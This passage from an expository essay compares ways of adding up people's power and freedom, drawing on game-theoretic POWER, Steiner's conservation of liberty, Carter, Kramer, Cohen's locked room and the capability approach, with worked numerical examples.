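POWERᵢ = uᵢ + gᵢ

Here uᵢ is the reward that the player can expect from their present strategy, and gᵢ is how much more they could get by switching to their best strategy while everyone else carries on as before. Game theorists call gᵢ the player's regret. It can't be negative, because the best strategy is at least as good as the present one. Now add up over all the players. In a constant-sum game the rewards total c, so

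Σ POWERᵢ = Σ uᵢ + Σ gᵢ = c + Σ gᵢ

The POWERs therefore add up to at least c, and the excess is the players' total regret. The sum equals c only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching strategies.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann gets 1 if the sides match, Ben gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1.

| Ann shows heads | Ben shows heads | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total regret | Sum of POWERs |
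|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half the time | Always | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| Half the time | Half the time | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, Ann wins every time, but Ben could win every time if he switched to tails. Each has the power to win against what the other is doing, though they can't both win. If Ann shows heads with probability p and Ben with probability q, the sum of their power is 1 + |p − ½| + |q − ½|, so it grows as either player becomes more predictable.

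Stavrianos suggests that collective POWER tends to fall as players' strategies improve, but it can also rise. Suppose Ann has been tossing her coin and notices that Ben always shows heads. If she starts showing heads every time, she doubles her winnings, and collective POWER rises from 1½ to 2 because she has become predictable too.

A player's POWER depends only on what the other players do, so the measure can't represent someone seizing power in a one-off game. Representing that would require a game where an action taken now changes what people can do later, and Stavrianos planned to extend the measure to games with several stages.

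One commenter on the post was underwhelmed because it seemed obvious that playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected the POWERs in a constant-sum game always to add up to the constant, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. He was also pleased to have a proof that used the same idea of power as his earlier work on single agents. The commenter then reread the post and was somewhat won over, having missed that several players might each do well by being the only one to switch strategies.

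Another commenter found it odd that people's total power is higher when everyone plays worse, and proposed measuring each player's "useful power" as a share of the total. Turner thought it misleading to force a changing quantity to be constant. But the sum of POWERs seems wrong as a measure of what people can achieve together, because Ann and Ben only ever have one win between them. An assistant told to maximise the sum would encourage both to be predictable. Shares wouldn't give a better total, since they always add up to the same number.

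### Shared and mixed goals

The equation Σ POWERᵢ = Σ uᵢ + Σ gᵢ holds in every game, including common-payoff games, where everyone gets the same reward. Suppose Ann and Ben both want light from the lamp that needs both switches on, and light is worth 1 to each of them. As with empowerment, each has a POWER of 1 if both switches are on and 0 if both are off, and both situations are equilibria. In any equilibrium of a common-payoff game, each player's POWER equals the shared reward, so moving from one equilibrium to another changes everyone's POWER by the same amount.

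Stavrianos suspected that the sum of the players' POWERs in these games equals the sum of their highest possible POWERs. The lamp example shows that this is true only if the players have found a good joint strategy. With both switches off, the sum is 0 although it could be 2, so people who agree completely can still leave one another powerless.

Many situations are mixed. In the earlier example of two people who could cooperate or defect, each has a POWER of 1 if the other cooperates and 1/3 if the other defects.

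| What the two people do | POWERs | Sum of rewards | Total regret | Sum of POWERs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 and 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 1 and 1/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Both defect | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both people gain POWER if they both switch from defecting to cooperating. If only one of them is defecting and they swap roles, one gains exactly what the other loses. Because the same game allows both kinds of change, it would be wrong to call it either zero-sum or positive-sum.

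### What makes power scarce

Under the theorem, one player's gain in POWER has to equal the others' losses if the players' rewards always add up to the same amount and nobody can do better by switching strategies. The rewards have to add up to that amount for every combination of goals the players might have, so if Ann's goal changes, Ben's has to change to match. This condition can't hold if people's goals vary independently.

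Suppose Ann and Ben each control one switch of the earlier lamp, which lights only when the switches differ. Each is equally likely to want light or darkness, independently of the other, and getting their wish is worth 1. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ann can always get her wish, and Ben gets his half the time, when they happen to agree. Their POWERs are then 1 and ½, and if they swap roles, Ben gains what Ann loses. But if both have been tossing coins to set their switches, each has only ½, and Ben can raise Ann's POWER to 1 without lowering his own by leaving his switch alone. A second lamp would give both of them 1. They face a trade-off only because they share one lamp and sometimes want different things from it, and only once they have stopped interfering with each other.

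Physical crowding can also bring people's power into conflict. Harris simulated two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, and gave them independent goals. The situations most useful to one agent tended not to be the most useful to the other, and this conflict was stronger when the agents could not share a square.

Influence over a single outcome is limited even among people who want the same thing. In a companion post under the name midco, Stavrianos measures an action's impact by how much it changes the expected outcome. Some actions raise the expectation and others lower it, so each person's impact has a variance, a measure of its spread. Stavrianos proves that these variances add up to at most the variance of the outcome.

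Suppose n people each toss a coin, and everyone receives a reward equal to the number of heads. The variance of the reward is n/4 and the variance of each person's impact is ¼, so each person has 1/n of the influence. With two people, each has half the influence and a POWER of 1.5, because each could choose to show heads and expect half a head from the other person. With ten people, each has a tenth of the influence but a POWER of 5.5. Adding people therefore reduces each person's power if power means influence over the outcome, but increases it if power means the ability to get a good outcome.

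Whether one person's gain is another's loss can also depend on whether they can compete again. Only one candidate can win an election for a single office, but the political theorist Mark Haugaard argues that democratic rules still increase the total amount of power, because the losers keep their ability to compete and may win next time, whereas the losers of a violent struggle may remain subordinate for good. Read finds this promising, but notes that it depends on the losers having a real chance of winning later. If the same people lose every election, the right to stand again gives them little power.

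## Is the total amount of freedom in a society fixed?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that people can take freedom from one another or hand it over, but can't create or destroy it. He calls this the Law of Conservation of Liberty, under which there is never "an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty". If he is right, adding up people's freedom is pointless because the total is always the same.

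Steiner came to the thesis by way of a puzzle about everyday comparisons. Steiner (1983), in *How Free*, observes that people readily call one person freer than another but hesitate when they think about their grounds for saying so. Is a poor farmer in the Appalachians freer than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison? Were the citizens of ancient Athens freer than people in today's welfare states? He wanted a way to answer that didn't depend on what anyone wants or values. Steiner (1975), in *Individual Liberty*, had already argued that being free comes down to possessing physical things, and *An Essay on Rights* (1994) gives the fullest version of the argument:

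- A person is unfree to do something only if someone else makes it impossible.
- Every action, fully described, needs particular things and places at a particular time. Nobody just sits down. They sit on this chair, now.
- If one person has control of those things at that time, nobody else does.
- So whenever someone gains the control that an action requires, someone else loses it, and the total stays the same.

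According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Steiner takes "impossible" literally, so he doesn't count threats as removing freedom. A robber who says "Your money or your life!" leaves you free to keep your money, though you will lose nearly all your freedom if he carries out the threat.

Steiner gives the example of Boris Becker and John McEnroe, who were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but, he says, were not both free to win. He also found a hint of his idea in an 1842 article by Karl Marx, who wrote that freedom of the press still exists under censorship, but that only the government has it. On this view, censorship moves a freedom from the writers to the censor.

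Steiner's theory of rights also relies on people controlling separate things. He requires rights to be compossible, so that everyone can exercise theirs at once. Many ordinary rights fail this test. Schmidtz (1996), in *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights*, discusses a florist who owes one person flowers and another the immediate return of the delivery van. Steiner avoids such conflicts by turning all rights into property rights over particular things at particular times. If no two people own the same thing at the same time, their rights can't conflict. Schmidtz doubts that people need a complete list of these rights in advance, since judges can settle conflicts as they come up.

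### A ratio that always adds up to one

To measure how free a person is, Steiner divides the number of actions the person is free to do by that number plus the number that other people prevent:

freedom = F / (F + U)

Suppose there are m possible actions, each needing a different thing, and n people who might do them. If exactly one person controls each thing, everyone's free actions add up to m. Each person's own free and prevented actions also add up to m, because whatever Ann doesn't control, someone else keeps from her. So

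Σ Fᵢ / (Fᵢ + Uᵢ) = Σ Fᵢ / m = m / m = 1

The total is 1 whether one person controls everything or everyone has an equal share. With n people, the average is 1/n, so each additional person lowers it.

This explains why Steiner denies that progress makes anyone freer. Many people can now fetch a can of beer from the refrigerator, which the ancient Athenians couldn't do, but Steiner's neighbour also has a refrigerator and won't let him near it. Inventions add to what people can do, but also to what others stop them from doing. Schmidtz reports that Steiner takes the net change to be always zero. If "net" means free actions minus prevented ones, that is right only for two people. With ten people, each new can of beer brings one freedom and nine unfreedoms, so the total would fall by eight. The ratio avoids this problem because its total is still 1.

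The ratio gives every action the same weight. Steiner considered weighting actions by their value, but thought that negative values led to absurd results. Suppose a woman is free to do two things, worth 10 and 8, and others prevent her from doing something worth −9. Letting her do it would then reduce her freedom. Schmidtz replies that this confuses the value of an action with the value of having the option. Jumping out of a third-floor window is very bad, but being able to jump is just worthless, so it should add zero. Weights would undermine the thesis that total freedom is fixed only if they differed between people, because giving a piano to a pianist would then increase the total.

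### The abolition of slavery

The end of slavery in the United States seems a clear case of a country becoming freer. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, points out that abolition freed some 12% of the population but also stopped slave-owners from forcing people to work, tying them up or beating them. The essay argues that the owners' loss was good but was still a loss of freedom, because being able to do something is different from being entitled to do it. Calculating the net effect would mean subtracting the owners' losses from the slaves' gains, and according to the essay there is probably no unit for doing so.

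Steiner has a unit for measuring freedom, and by his reckoning freeing the slaves didn't change the total, because control over their bodies and time passed from the owners to the slaves themselves. He can still condemn slavery for how it distributed freedom. Berblinger (2000) explains in *Das Recht auf gleiche ursprüngliche Freiheit* that Steiner's theory of justice gives everyone a right to equal original freedom, which includes owning oneself and having an equal share in the value of natural resources.

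But it's doubtful that the slaves' gains and the owners' losses were equal. An owner who kept a woman from visiting her children gained control over where she went, but he was no more able to visit his own. The gains and losses are equal only if deciding what someone else does counts as much as doing it oneself. Under that assumption, a plain sum also gives mastery and freedom equal weight.

Steiner could answer that the owner possessed the woman's body as he possessed his plough, and so could put it to any use that she could. But owners ruled mostly by orders and threats, and threats don't remove freedom on Steiner's definition. By that definition, a slave who stayed on the plantation for fear of a whipping was free to leave, as long as nobody would have physically stopped her. So the thesis covers chains, locked doors and capture, but leaves out much of what made slavery oppressive. It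 also leaves out part of how the law ended slavery, which was by threatening people who would otherwise have kept slaves.

### Two people and one seat

The thesis also depends on the claim that two people can't both be free to do something that only one of them can do. Schmidtz disputes this. Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede the match, and nobody prevented either of them, although they couldn't both have conceded. Similarly, a passenger may be free to take a bus seat because nobody else *will* take it, even though somebody else could.

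The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer has developed this idea into a theory. *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (Kramer 2010) holds that a person is free to do whatever they are able to do. A person is unfree to do something if they would be able to do it were it not for what other people do or are disposed to do, whether or not the person ever tries to do it. Dispositions matter because freedom concerns what would happen if someone acted differently. *On the Counterfactual Dimension of Negative Liberty* (Kramer 2003) therefore argues that nobody can tell whether a person is free to do something without knowing how others would respond.

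Suppose one seat is empty and Ann and Ben are both standing. If each would let the other sit, both are free to take the seat. If Ben would push past Ann and she would let him, only Ben is free to take it. If each would block the other, neither is free to take it. The number of people free to take the seat can therefore be two, one or zero, depending on how each would treat the other. G. A. Cohen's example of a locked room that any one prisoner, but only one, can leave relies on the same point.

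Steiner's defence is that two people who both *attempt* to win can't both succeed. That is true, but it's a poor test of freedom, because a prisoner who never tries the door is still unfree to leave, and Steiner's own definition doesn't mention trying. He could instead hold fixed what everyone actually does, but the total would still vary. Ann isn't free to take the seat once Ben is sitting in it, but if both remain standing, nobody is preventing either of them from taking it, and the total is two.

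Kramer also imagines a recluse who is strong enough to dominate everybody else but firmly unwilling to. In Kramer's view this strength does little to reduce anyone else's freedom, so the recluse could become stronger without a matching loss for others. Republican theorists such as Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner disagree, because they hold that being at someone's mercy is itself a loss of freedom, even if that person never interferes. But Kramer needs only one case where a gain has no matching loss, and the polite passengers provide one even if the recluse doesn't.

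### Counting combinations of actions

Ian Carter, a former student of Steiner's, accepts much of Steiner's definition but changes the unit of measurement. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), he says that a neighbour's wall makes him unfree to enter the garden only if climbing it is impossible, not just very hard. *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) counts sets of actions that a person can perform together or one after another, rather than single actions.

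The change helps account for threats and laws. People can usually still protest when a law forbids it, but if the police will jail protesters, they can't protest and then spend the next month at home. The law therefore removes many combinations of actions, even though each action is still possible by itself. Carter also considers how likely others are to interfere, so people who live under an unpredictable master may be less free even while he leaves them alone.

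Under this approach, a person's freedom is not proportional to the number of things they control. Suppose Ann and Ben divide four switches between them, and each switch controls a different lamp. Someone with k switches can produce 2ᵏ patterns of light.

| Switches held by Ann and Ben | Patterns each can produce | Sum of patterns | Sum in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 4 |
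| 4 and 0 | 16 and 1 | 17 | 4 |

If freedom is the number of combinations, the total changes when a switch changes hands, so Steiner's law fails. The total is also highest when Ann has every switch, which is an awkward result. If freedom is the logarithm of that number, the law holds exactly, as long as no switch affects what another can do.

Carter discusses the freedom of groups as well as individuals, and we can count combinations for a group too. Ann and Ben can together produce 16 patterns however they divide the four switches. Steiner claims this kind of stability for total freedom, but the number of patterns isn't fixed, because a fifth switch would double it to 32.

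Steiner could count only single actions, not combinations of them, but he would then have to say that a law everyone obeys for fear of prison takes away no freedom. Berblinger examines Steiner's theory using Carter's measure and concludes that the assumption that total freedom is constant can be refuted from within the theory, and that giving it up changes the character of Steiner's conclusions.

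### New things and better arrangements

Steiner's total stays constant in the refrigerator example because he measures freedom as a ratio. If everyone's possessions double, everyone can do twice as many things, but others also keep them from doing twice as many things, so every ratio stays the same. Countries' shares of world power always add up to 1 for the same reason. Steiner could still be right that nobody has gained relative to anyone else, but people who ask whether a society has become freer usually want to know more than that.

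Kramer avoids the problem by separating unfreedom from inability. He can't run a mile in under three minutes, but nobody is stopping him, so he is neither free nor unfree to do it. In the same way, the Athenians were unable to fetch a cold beer, but not unfree to. An invention that makes people able to do something new gives them a new freedom without anyone having to lose one. Steiner can reply that freedom is a relation between people, and that overcoming natural limits is a job for engineers and doctors. But then the total stays constant partly because Steiner doesn't count the freedom people gain by overcoming those limits, which could increase it.

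People can also destroy freedom without anyone gaining it. If two armies each lay mines across the same strip of land, each stops the other from crossing. By Steiner's definition, both armies are unfree to cross, and nobody else is free to. The calculation that gave a total of 1 was based on the assumption that exactly one person controls each thing, but here nobody has the control needed to cross.

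Even when people divide up all the available control, what they can do with it depends on how they divide it. Suppose Ann and Ben live at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge.

| Arrangement | Ann's share of control | Ben's share of control | Who can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann controls the whole bridge | 1 | 0 | Ann |
| Each controls the nearer half and keeps the other off it | ½ | ½ | Nobody |
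| They take turns controlling the whole bridge, an hour at a time | ½ | ½ | Both |

The shares always add up to 1, but the number of people who can cross varies from zero to two. Steiner can point out that crossing is only one use of a bridge, and that if we count every use of every metre in every minute, neither person can gain a metre without the other losing it. But most of what people want to do requires several things or places in the right order. Steiner's argument therefore shows that *exclusive control* over a given stock of things is constant, but not that freedom is, because people can do more with the same amount of control if they arrange it well.

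Property rights are partly a means of doing this. Schmidtz compares rights to rules of the road, which let drivers get home without stopping at every junction to argue about whose journey is more important. Each driver gives way at some junctions, but all can travel further in an evening than they could without the rules.

### If only distribution is left

If Steiner were right that the total is fixed, every society would already have as much freedom as possible, including those with slavery. A policy of maximising total freedom would therefore give no reason either to abolish slavery or to keep it. Schmidtz notes that Steiner would not have to argue with people who want to violate some individuals' rights to increase total freedom, since no violation could increase it. The only remaining question would be how much freedom each person should have.

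The total is constant for the world as a whole, however, so a single country could still increase its own total by conquering another. Steiner seems to have this in mind in *How Free* when he remarks that one country's military imperialism doesn't excuse another's despotism. He doesn't think countries have claims of their own to a certain amount of liberty. He says few people have any intuitions about what societies are entitled to apart from their views about individuals.

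An inequality-averse total would still be somewhat useful. For example, if we add up the square roots of people's shares, the total is about 1.41 when two people have half each and 1 when one person has everything. Maximising this total would equalise people's shares, which is roughly what Steiner wants. But the total would be the same whether people take turns on the bridge or are in a standoff where nobody can cross, since the shares are equal in both cases.

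### The most extensive liberty

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) holds that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. This seems to require a way of telling which system of liberties is the most extensive. In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that extent can't settle which system to choose. Rawls's example was rules of debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like so that everyone can have a hearing. Hart agreed that such rules are worth having, but he thought this was because they exchange one liberty for another that people have reason to value more, not because they produce a greater amount of liberty.

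Onora O'Neill made a similar point in *The Most Extensive Liberty* (1980). If one set of liberties contains everything in another and more, it is clearly more extensive. But there can be many sets of compatible liberties that can't be expanded without conflict, and none of these contains any of the others. For example, villagers might all be free to walk anywhere on a piece of land, or each be free to fence off a plot, and neither arrangement includes the other. Counting the liberties doesn't show which set is more extensive either, because walking anywhere could be one liberty or a thousand, depending on how finely one divides up the land.

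*Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* illustrates the difficulty with a comparison from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Londoners could vote and practise their religion while people in communist Albania could not, but Albania had few traffic lights. Suppose that in a year red lights stop people 18,623,545 times, while a ban on voting stops them 42,658 times. Hardly anyone would conclude that traffic lights are the greater threat to freedom. One could instead count general types of action, such as voting and driving, but the result would depend on how one defines the types.

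Steiner has a scale on which every complete division of control gets the same score. Hart and O'Neill deny that there is a suitable scale at all, so they don't claim that the amount of liberty is constant. On either view, someone choosing between complete systems of liberties has to appeal to something other than their extent. Rawls came to accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups his later work with that of Ronald Dworkin, who treats "maximal liberty" as shorthand for an adequate list of particular liberties, chosen for the sake of other values.

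Carter disagrees. According to Liedtke (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice*, Carter believes that freedom is valuable in itself and should help determine what justice requires, which it can't do if we need a theory of justice to decide which freedoms count. His measure could also answer the Albanian example. A driver at a red light loses a minute, but someone imprisoned for praying loses almost everything they could have done during the sentence. Counting combinations of actions could therefore show that Albania was less free, without assuming that religion matters more than driving. But the result would depend on the punishment. If the state punished prayer with a small fine, the ban would remove few combinations of actions, and Carter's measure would treat it as a minor restriction.

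## How should options be counted when not everyone can use them?

Carter counts the combinations of actions that one person can perform. A similar question arises when two people each have an option but can't both use it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983).

Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to open the door, but the door lets only that person out and then shuts for good. Nobody tries to leave. Cohen argued that each of the ten is free to leave, because nobody else is using the key. But each is free only as long as the other nine stay, and the ten can't all get out, so he called them collectively unfree.

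Cohen's real subject was the working class. Marxists say that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour, and their opponents reply that any worker can rise out of the working class. Cohen thought both had a point. He believed there were more ways out than workers trying to take them, so each worker was free to leave, but there were not enough for everyone. George Brenkert denied that each worker was free to leave, and *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen 1985) defends the claim against him. *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (Ehring 2020) reads Cohen as saying that "workers are forced" can be false of workers individually but true of them collectively.

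The locked room is a problem for anyone who wants to add up people's freedom. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt (2020) compares it with a second room, which all ten people can leave one after another. The people in the second room are surely freer, but if nobody leaves either room, each person in both seems free to leave, so the totals are the same.

### Replies to Cohen

One could explain the difference by adding collective freedom to the total as a separate item. Schmidt objects that everyone belongs to countless groups, such as a church or the people who share a surname, and that nobody has a good rule for choosing which groups to include. Frank Hindriks goes further and holds that only groups able to make decisions can be free or unfree, which would include companies but not ten strangers in a room.

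Other replies still assess the freedom of individuals but change what makes an individual free. If an option counts only when it is compossible, meaning that everyone can use it at once, as Steiner requires of rights, then nobody in Cohen's room is free to leave. John Gray objects that nobody would be free to make a phone call either, since a telephone network can't carry calls from all its subscribers at once.

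Kramer points out that a person can leave Cohen's room only by trapping nine others. He thinks this option is less valuable than leaving without trapping anyone, and his measure of freedom depends on the value of options as well as their number. On this measure, each person in Cohen's room is less free than in the second room. Schmidt replies with a case where one prisoner can trap the others without wronging them. Nine of the prisoners are criminals who, if trapped, would serve only the sentences they deserve. The tenth is innocent, has to wait two hours before leaving, and would stay locked up for life if anyone else left first. During those two hours, any of the other nine could take away nearly all of the innocent prisoner's freedom, and Kramer's explanation leaves this out.

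Schmidt's own explanation is that the prisoners dominate one another. Each can lock up the rest for good, and the victims could neither undo this nor punish it. A prisoner's only protection is to leave first, which locks up everyone else. A telephone subscriber has no such power, because it takes many callers to block one call. This explains well why Cohen's room is worse than a busy network, but it doesn't provide a number for either.

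It also doesn't fit Cohen's workers very well, as Schmidt acknowledges, because a worker who starts a business doesn't usually trap the others. Carter's answer seems better here. Workers who want to rise must work hard and save for years, which rules out many other things they could have done, and they may still fail. Someone who is already rich has more combinations of actions available, so workers have less *individual* freedom even if each of them could leave the working class.

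### Ten bits or three and a half

Suppose leaving and staying are the only options in Cohen's room. Each of the ten prisoners has two options, or 1 bit, so the plain sum is 10 bits. Ten independent yes-or-no choices would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint outcomes, but here there are only 11, because either nobody leaves or exactly one person does. Their joint power is therefore log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. With a hundred prisoners, the plain sum would be 100 bits, but their joint power would be only about 6.7 bits.

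The sum errs in the same direction whenever people's options conflict. Let Oᵢ be the set of everything that person i does in at least one possible joint outcome, and let J be the set of possible joint outcomes. Each joint outcome is a list with one entry for each person, and person i's entry always comes from Oᵢ. So every member of J is also one of the combinations we get by choosing freely from O₁, O₂ and so on. There are |O₁| × |O₂| × … × |Oₙ| such combinations, where |O| is the number of options in O. Therefore

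|J| ≤ |O₁| × |O₂| × … × |Oₙ|

and, taking logarithms,

log₂ |J| ≤ log₂ |O₁| + log₂ |O₂| + … + log₂ |Oₙ|

The two sides are equal only if every combination is possible. Otherwise the sum of the logarithms is too high.

This proof relies on counting everything a person could do under *some* behaviour by the others. If we count only what each person can do given the others' actual behaviour, the sum can be too low. Suppose Ann is about to leave. She has two options, since she could still stay, but each of the others has only one. Her decision has reduced the sum from 10 bits to 1, although there are still 11 joint outcomes.

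### Counting joint outcomes

The most direct fix is to stop adding and use log₂ |J| as the total. This gives 3.46 bits for Cohen's room and 10 for the room that everyone can leave, so it ranks them correctly. It also partly avoids the problem of choosing among groups, since a total that covers everyone concerned involves only one group.

But the number of joint outcomes doesn't show who has the options. Suppose a jailer takes the key and decides which prisoner, if any, goes free. There are still 11 possible outcomes for the prisoners, or 3.46 bits, though they no longer control which one occurs. We could count only outcomes that the prisoners can bring about themselves, but that wouldn't show whether one of them always decides for the rest. Giving more weight to the least powerful people requires a number for each person, which a count of joint outcomes doesn't provide.

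### Weighting options by their chance of success

Goal-attainment power does provide individual numbers, and it gives less weight to an option that is likely to fail. Suppose Ann wants to leave, each of the other nine tries to leave with probability p, and chance decides who gets the key if several people try. If all ten try with probability p, somebody gets out with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Each of the ten is equally likely to be that person, so Ann gets out with a tenth of this probability. Dividing by p, the probability that she tries, gives her chance of success if she does:

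(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) / 10p

With p = ½ this is about 0.20. Ann can always stay if she wants to, so her power is log₂ (1 + 0.20^ζ), ignoring delay. Adding the same amount for all ten people gives these totals:

| Chance that each other person tries | Chance of getting out | Total with ζ = 1, in bits | Total with ζ = 2, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 0.65 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.56 |
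| 1 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The total can be above or below the joint power of 3.46 bits, depending on how much competition we assume. When competition is strong, the total falls below 3.46 bits partly because the prisoners leave who goes to chance, although they could agree on it.

The correction also makes no difference in the case Cohen described. He stipulates that nobody tries to leave, so an accurate model of the prisoners' behaviour has p = 0, and both rooms get 10 bits. Schmidt makes the same objection to measures of freedom that weight options by their probability.

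Heitzig and Potham avoid this result by averaging over the goals that other people might have, regardless of what they actually want. If each prisoner is equally likely to want to leave or stay, p is ½. Cohen's room then has a much lower total than the room that everyone can leave, even if all ten prisoners are content to stay. A drawback is that people lose power because of competitors who may not exist.

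Another possibility is to measure how much would have to change for someone to lose an option. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) develops measures of freedom that take account of this kind of robustness. In Cohen's room, Ann's option to leave is fragile because one other person's change of mind, however unlikely, is enough to trap her. Measuring robustness fits Schmidt's explanation better than using a probability does. But Ann would also count as less free on this measure even if the others were as unwilling to use their power as Kramer's recluse.

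### Allocating the key first

The overcounting also stops if we decide who gets the key before counting anyone's options. If Ann gets it, she has two options and everyone else has one, so the sum is 1 bit. There are now two joint outcomes, which is also 1 bit. The two figures match whenever people have separate shares, just as they did for people in separate rooms. Since an allocation permits only some of the outcomes that were possible before, the sum cannot exceed the original joint power.

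However, it can be much smaller. The 1 bit here leaves out the decision about who gets the key, which is part of the power of whoever makes it, whether that is the prisoners together or a jailer. Allocation also removes options that people could have used. If Ann has the key but would rather stay, Ben could leave in her place, but his score is the same as if she had left.

A lottery for the key seems fair, but it makes the total depend on when we measure power. After the draw, one person has 1 bit and the rest have none, so the total is 1 bit, and each person's expected power over the possible draws is a tenth of a bit. Before the draw, everyone has a one-in-ten chance of getting out. With ζ = 2, this gives each person about 0.014 bits of goal-attainment power, or 0.14 bits in total.

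### Capabilities that depend on other people

Economists met the same problem in the capability approach, which Amartya Sen developed as an alternative to judging people's lives by their income or happiness. Sen calls what a person manages to do or be "functionings", such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve. A difference in capability explains why someone who fasts is better off than someone who is starving, although neither is eating. But what one person could achieve may depend on what others choose.

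Kaushik Basu raised this difficulty in 1987, and Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, illustrate it with a market where two people trade two goods. To add numbers to their example, suppose Ann has ten apples, Ben has ten loaves, and they trade one for one. In the textbook account, each can choose any combination of up to ten items, which makes 66 combinations in whole items. Each ends up with five apples and five loaves. If Ben sticks to that choice, however, only five of each are left for Ann, so she can choose from only 36 combinations. Counting each person's 66 combinations separately and adding them in bits gives 12.1, but the supply of apples and loaves limits their joint choices to 11.5 bits.

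Basu and López-Calva also show that such sets are easy to inflate. Suppose a law let Ben have any combination he likes less than the one he already gets. He wouldn't use it, so the market outcome would stay the same, but his set of options would be much larger. They conclude that nobody should think better of a society because of such a ploy.

Their other example compares a cocktail party with a train, each with a hundred people and ten seats. One seat stays free in both cases, at the party because most guests prefer to stand, and on the train only because everybody is too polite to take it. Basu and López-Calva say that everyone at the party is free to sit, but not everyone on the train is. They write, "One person's freedom can depend on another person's preference."

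None of the repairs can account for this judgement:

- The number of joint outcomes is the same in both places. Choosing up to ten sitters from a hundred people gives about 44 bits.
- A model of people's actual behaviour predicts in both places that anyone who goes for the last seat will get it.
- A model that assumes everyone is equally likely to want a seat or not gives a person who wants one a chance of about 0.2 in both places.
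- Giving ten people the right to sit leaves the other ninety with nothing, even at the party.

A measure could distinguish the party from the train only if it used information about what people want. It's unclear whether it should, though, because by Kramer's reasoning about polite passengers, everyone on the train is free to sit too.

Basu and López-Calva note that the problem doesn't arise for strategies in game theory, because a player's strategies don't depend on what others choose. Each prisoner in Cohen's room can always *try* to leave, so each has one bit, and these add up to the 10 bits in the 1,024 combinations of trying and not trying. But those combinations of attempts lead to only 11 different results. Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, asks how we should compare a person's capabilities in two games where that person has the same strategies but the other players have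 different ones. Counting the person's strategies can't answer this, because the count is the same in both games. It is also the same in Cohen's room as in the room that everyone can leave.

Schokkaert sees more promise in what Sen calls refined functionings, which describe what a person does together with the alternatives or the process of choice. Fasting when food is available is then a different achievement from going without food because there is none. Researchers don't have to list everything a person could have done, which they can't observe directly. But refined functionings don't solve Cohen's puzzle without a further refinement, because the people in both rooms are staying when they could have left. Basu and López-Calva suggest that researchers may for now have to judge societies by what people achieve, as the UN's Human Development Index does. That would also give the two rooms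 the same score, since nobody leaves either room.

People's options can depend on other people even when nothing is scarce. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which villagers can buy bicycles to reach better-paid work. Suppose their earnings are spread evenly between 100 and 200, a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half, and the only seller can make as many as people want for 40 each. The most profitable single price is 70, and only people who earn at least 140 gain by paying it. If the top earnings rise to 300, with an even spread from 100 upwards, the most profitable price rises to 95, and only people who earn at least 190 will buy. Someone who earns 150 no longer gains by buying a bicycle, although neither her earnings nor the cost of making a bicycle has changed.

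### Rivalry and congestion

The key in Cohen's room is strictly rivalrous, because one person's use removes the option for everyone else. The same is true of a square in a grid world that only one agent can occupy. Gray's telephone network is merely prone to congestion, because a call interferes with others only when many people are already calling.

We can see the difference by varying how many people can use an option at once. Suppose ten people share a telephone network and each can either call or not. A network with one line has the same structure as Cohen's room. The weighted totals below use ζ = 2 and assume that each person wants to call with probability ½. In the last column, a call counts as an option only if all ten people can call at the same time.

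| Lines | Plain sum, in bits | Joint outcomes, in bits | Weighted by chance, in bits | Lines allocated first, in bits | Compossible options only, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.46 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.32 | 8.23 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.999 | 9.997 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With nine lines, the plain sum is almost right, because it wrongly includes only the combination where all ten people call. The compossibility rule gives zero, which supports Gray's objection. Counting only guaranteed power would also give zero, since the other nine people could take every line. Allocating the lines works well with nine lines but badly with five, where it ignores that people who aren't calling leave their lines free for others.

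Congestion can also make an option worse without removing it. If ten people can all drive to town at once, every combination of driving and staying at home is possible, so both the plain sum and the number of joint outcomes give 10 bits however bad the traffic is. Goal-attainment power, however, falls as the journey gets longer. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per minute and traffic lengthens the journey from 20 minutes to 40. The capability of someone who wants to be in town then falls from 0.82 to 0.67. With ζ = 2 and staying at home as the only other goal, that person's power falls from 0.74 to 0.53 bits.

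Whether people's options conflict can therefore depend on how we describe those options. All ten drivers can get to town, but they may not all be able to get there within 20 minutes. If we count "in town within 20 minutes" as a separate option, the traffic jam becomes a case of more people than places, and the plain sum is again too high.

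## Does counting only guaranteed powers remove the conflicts?

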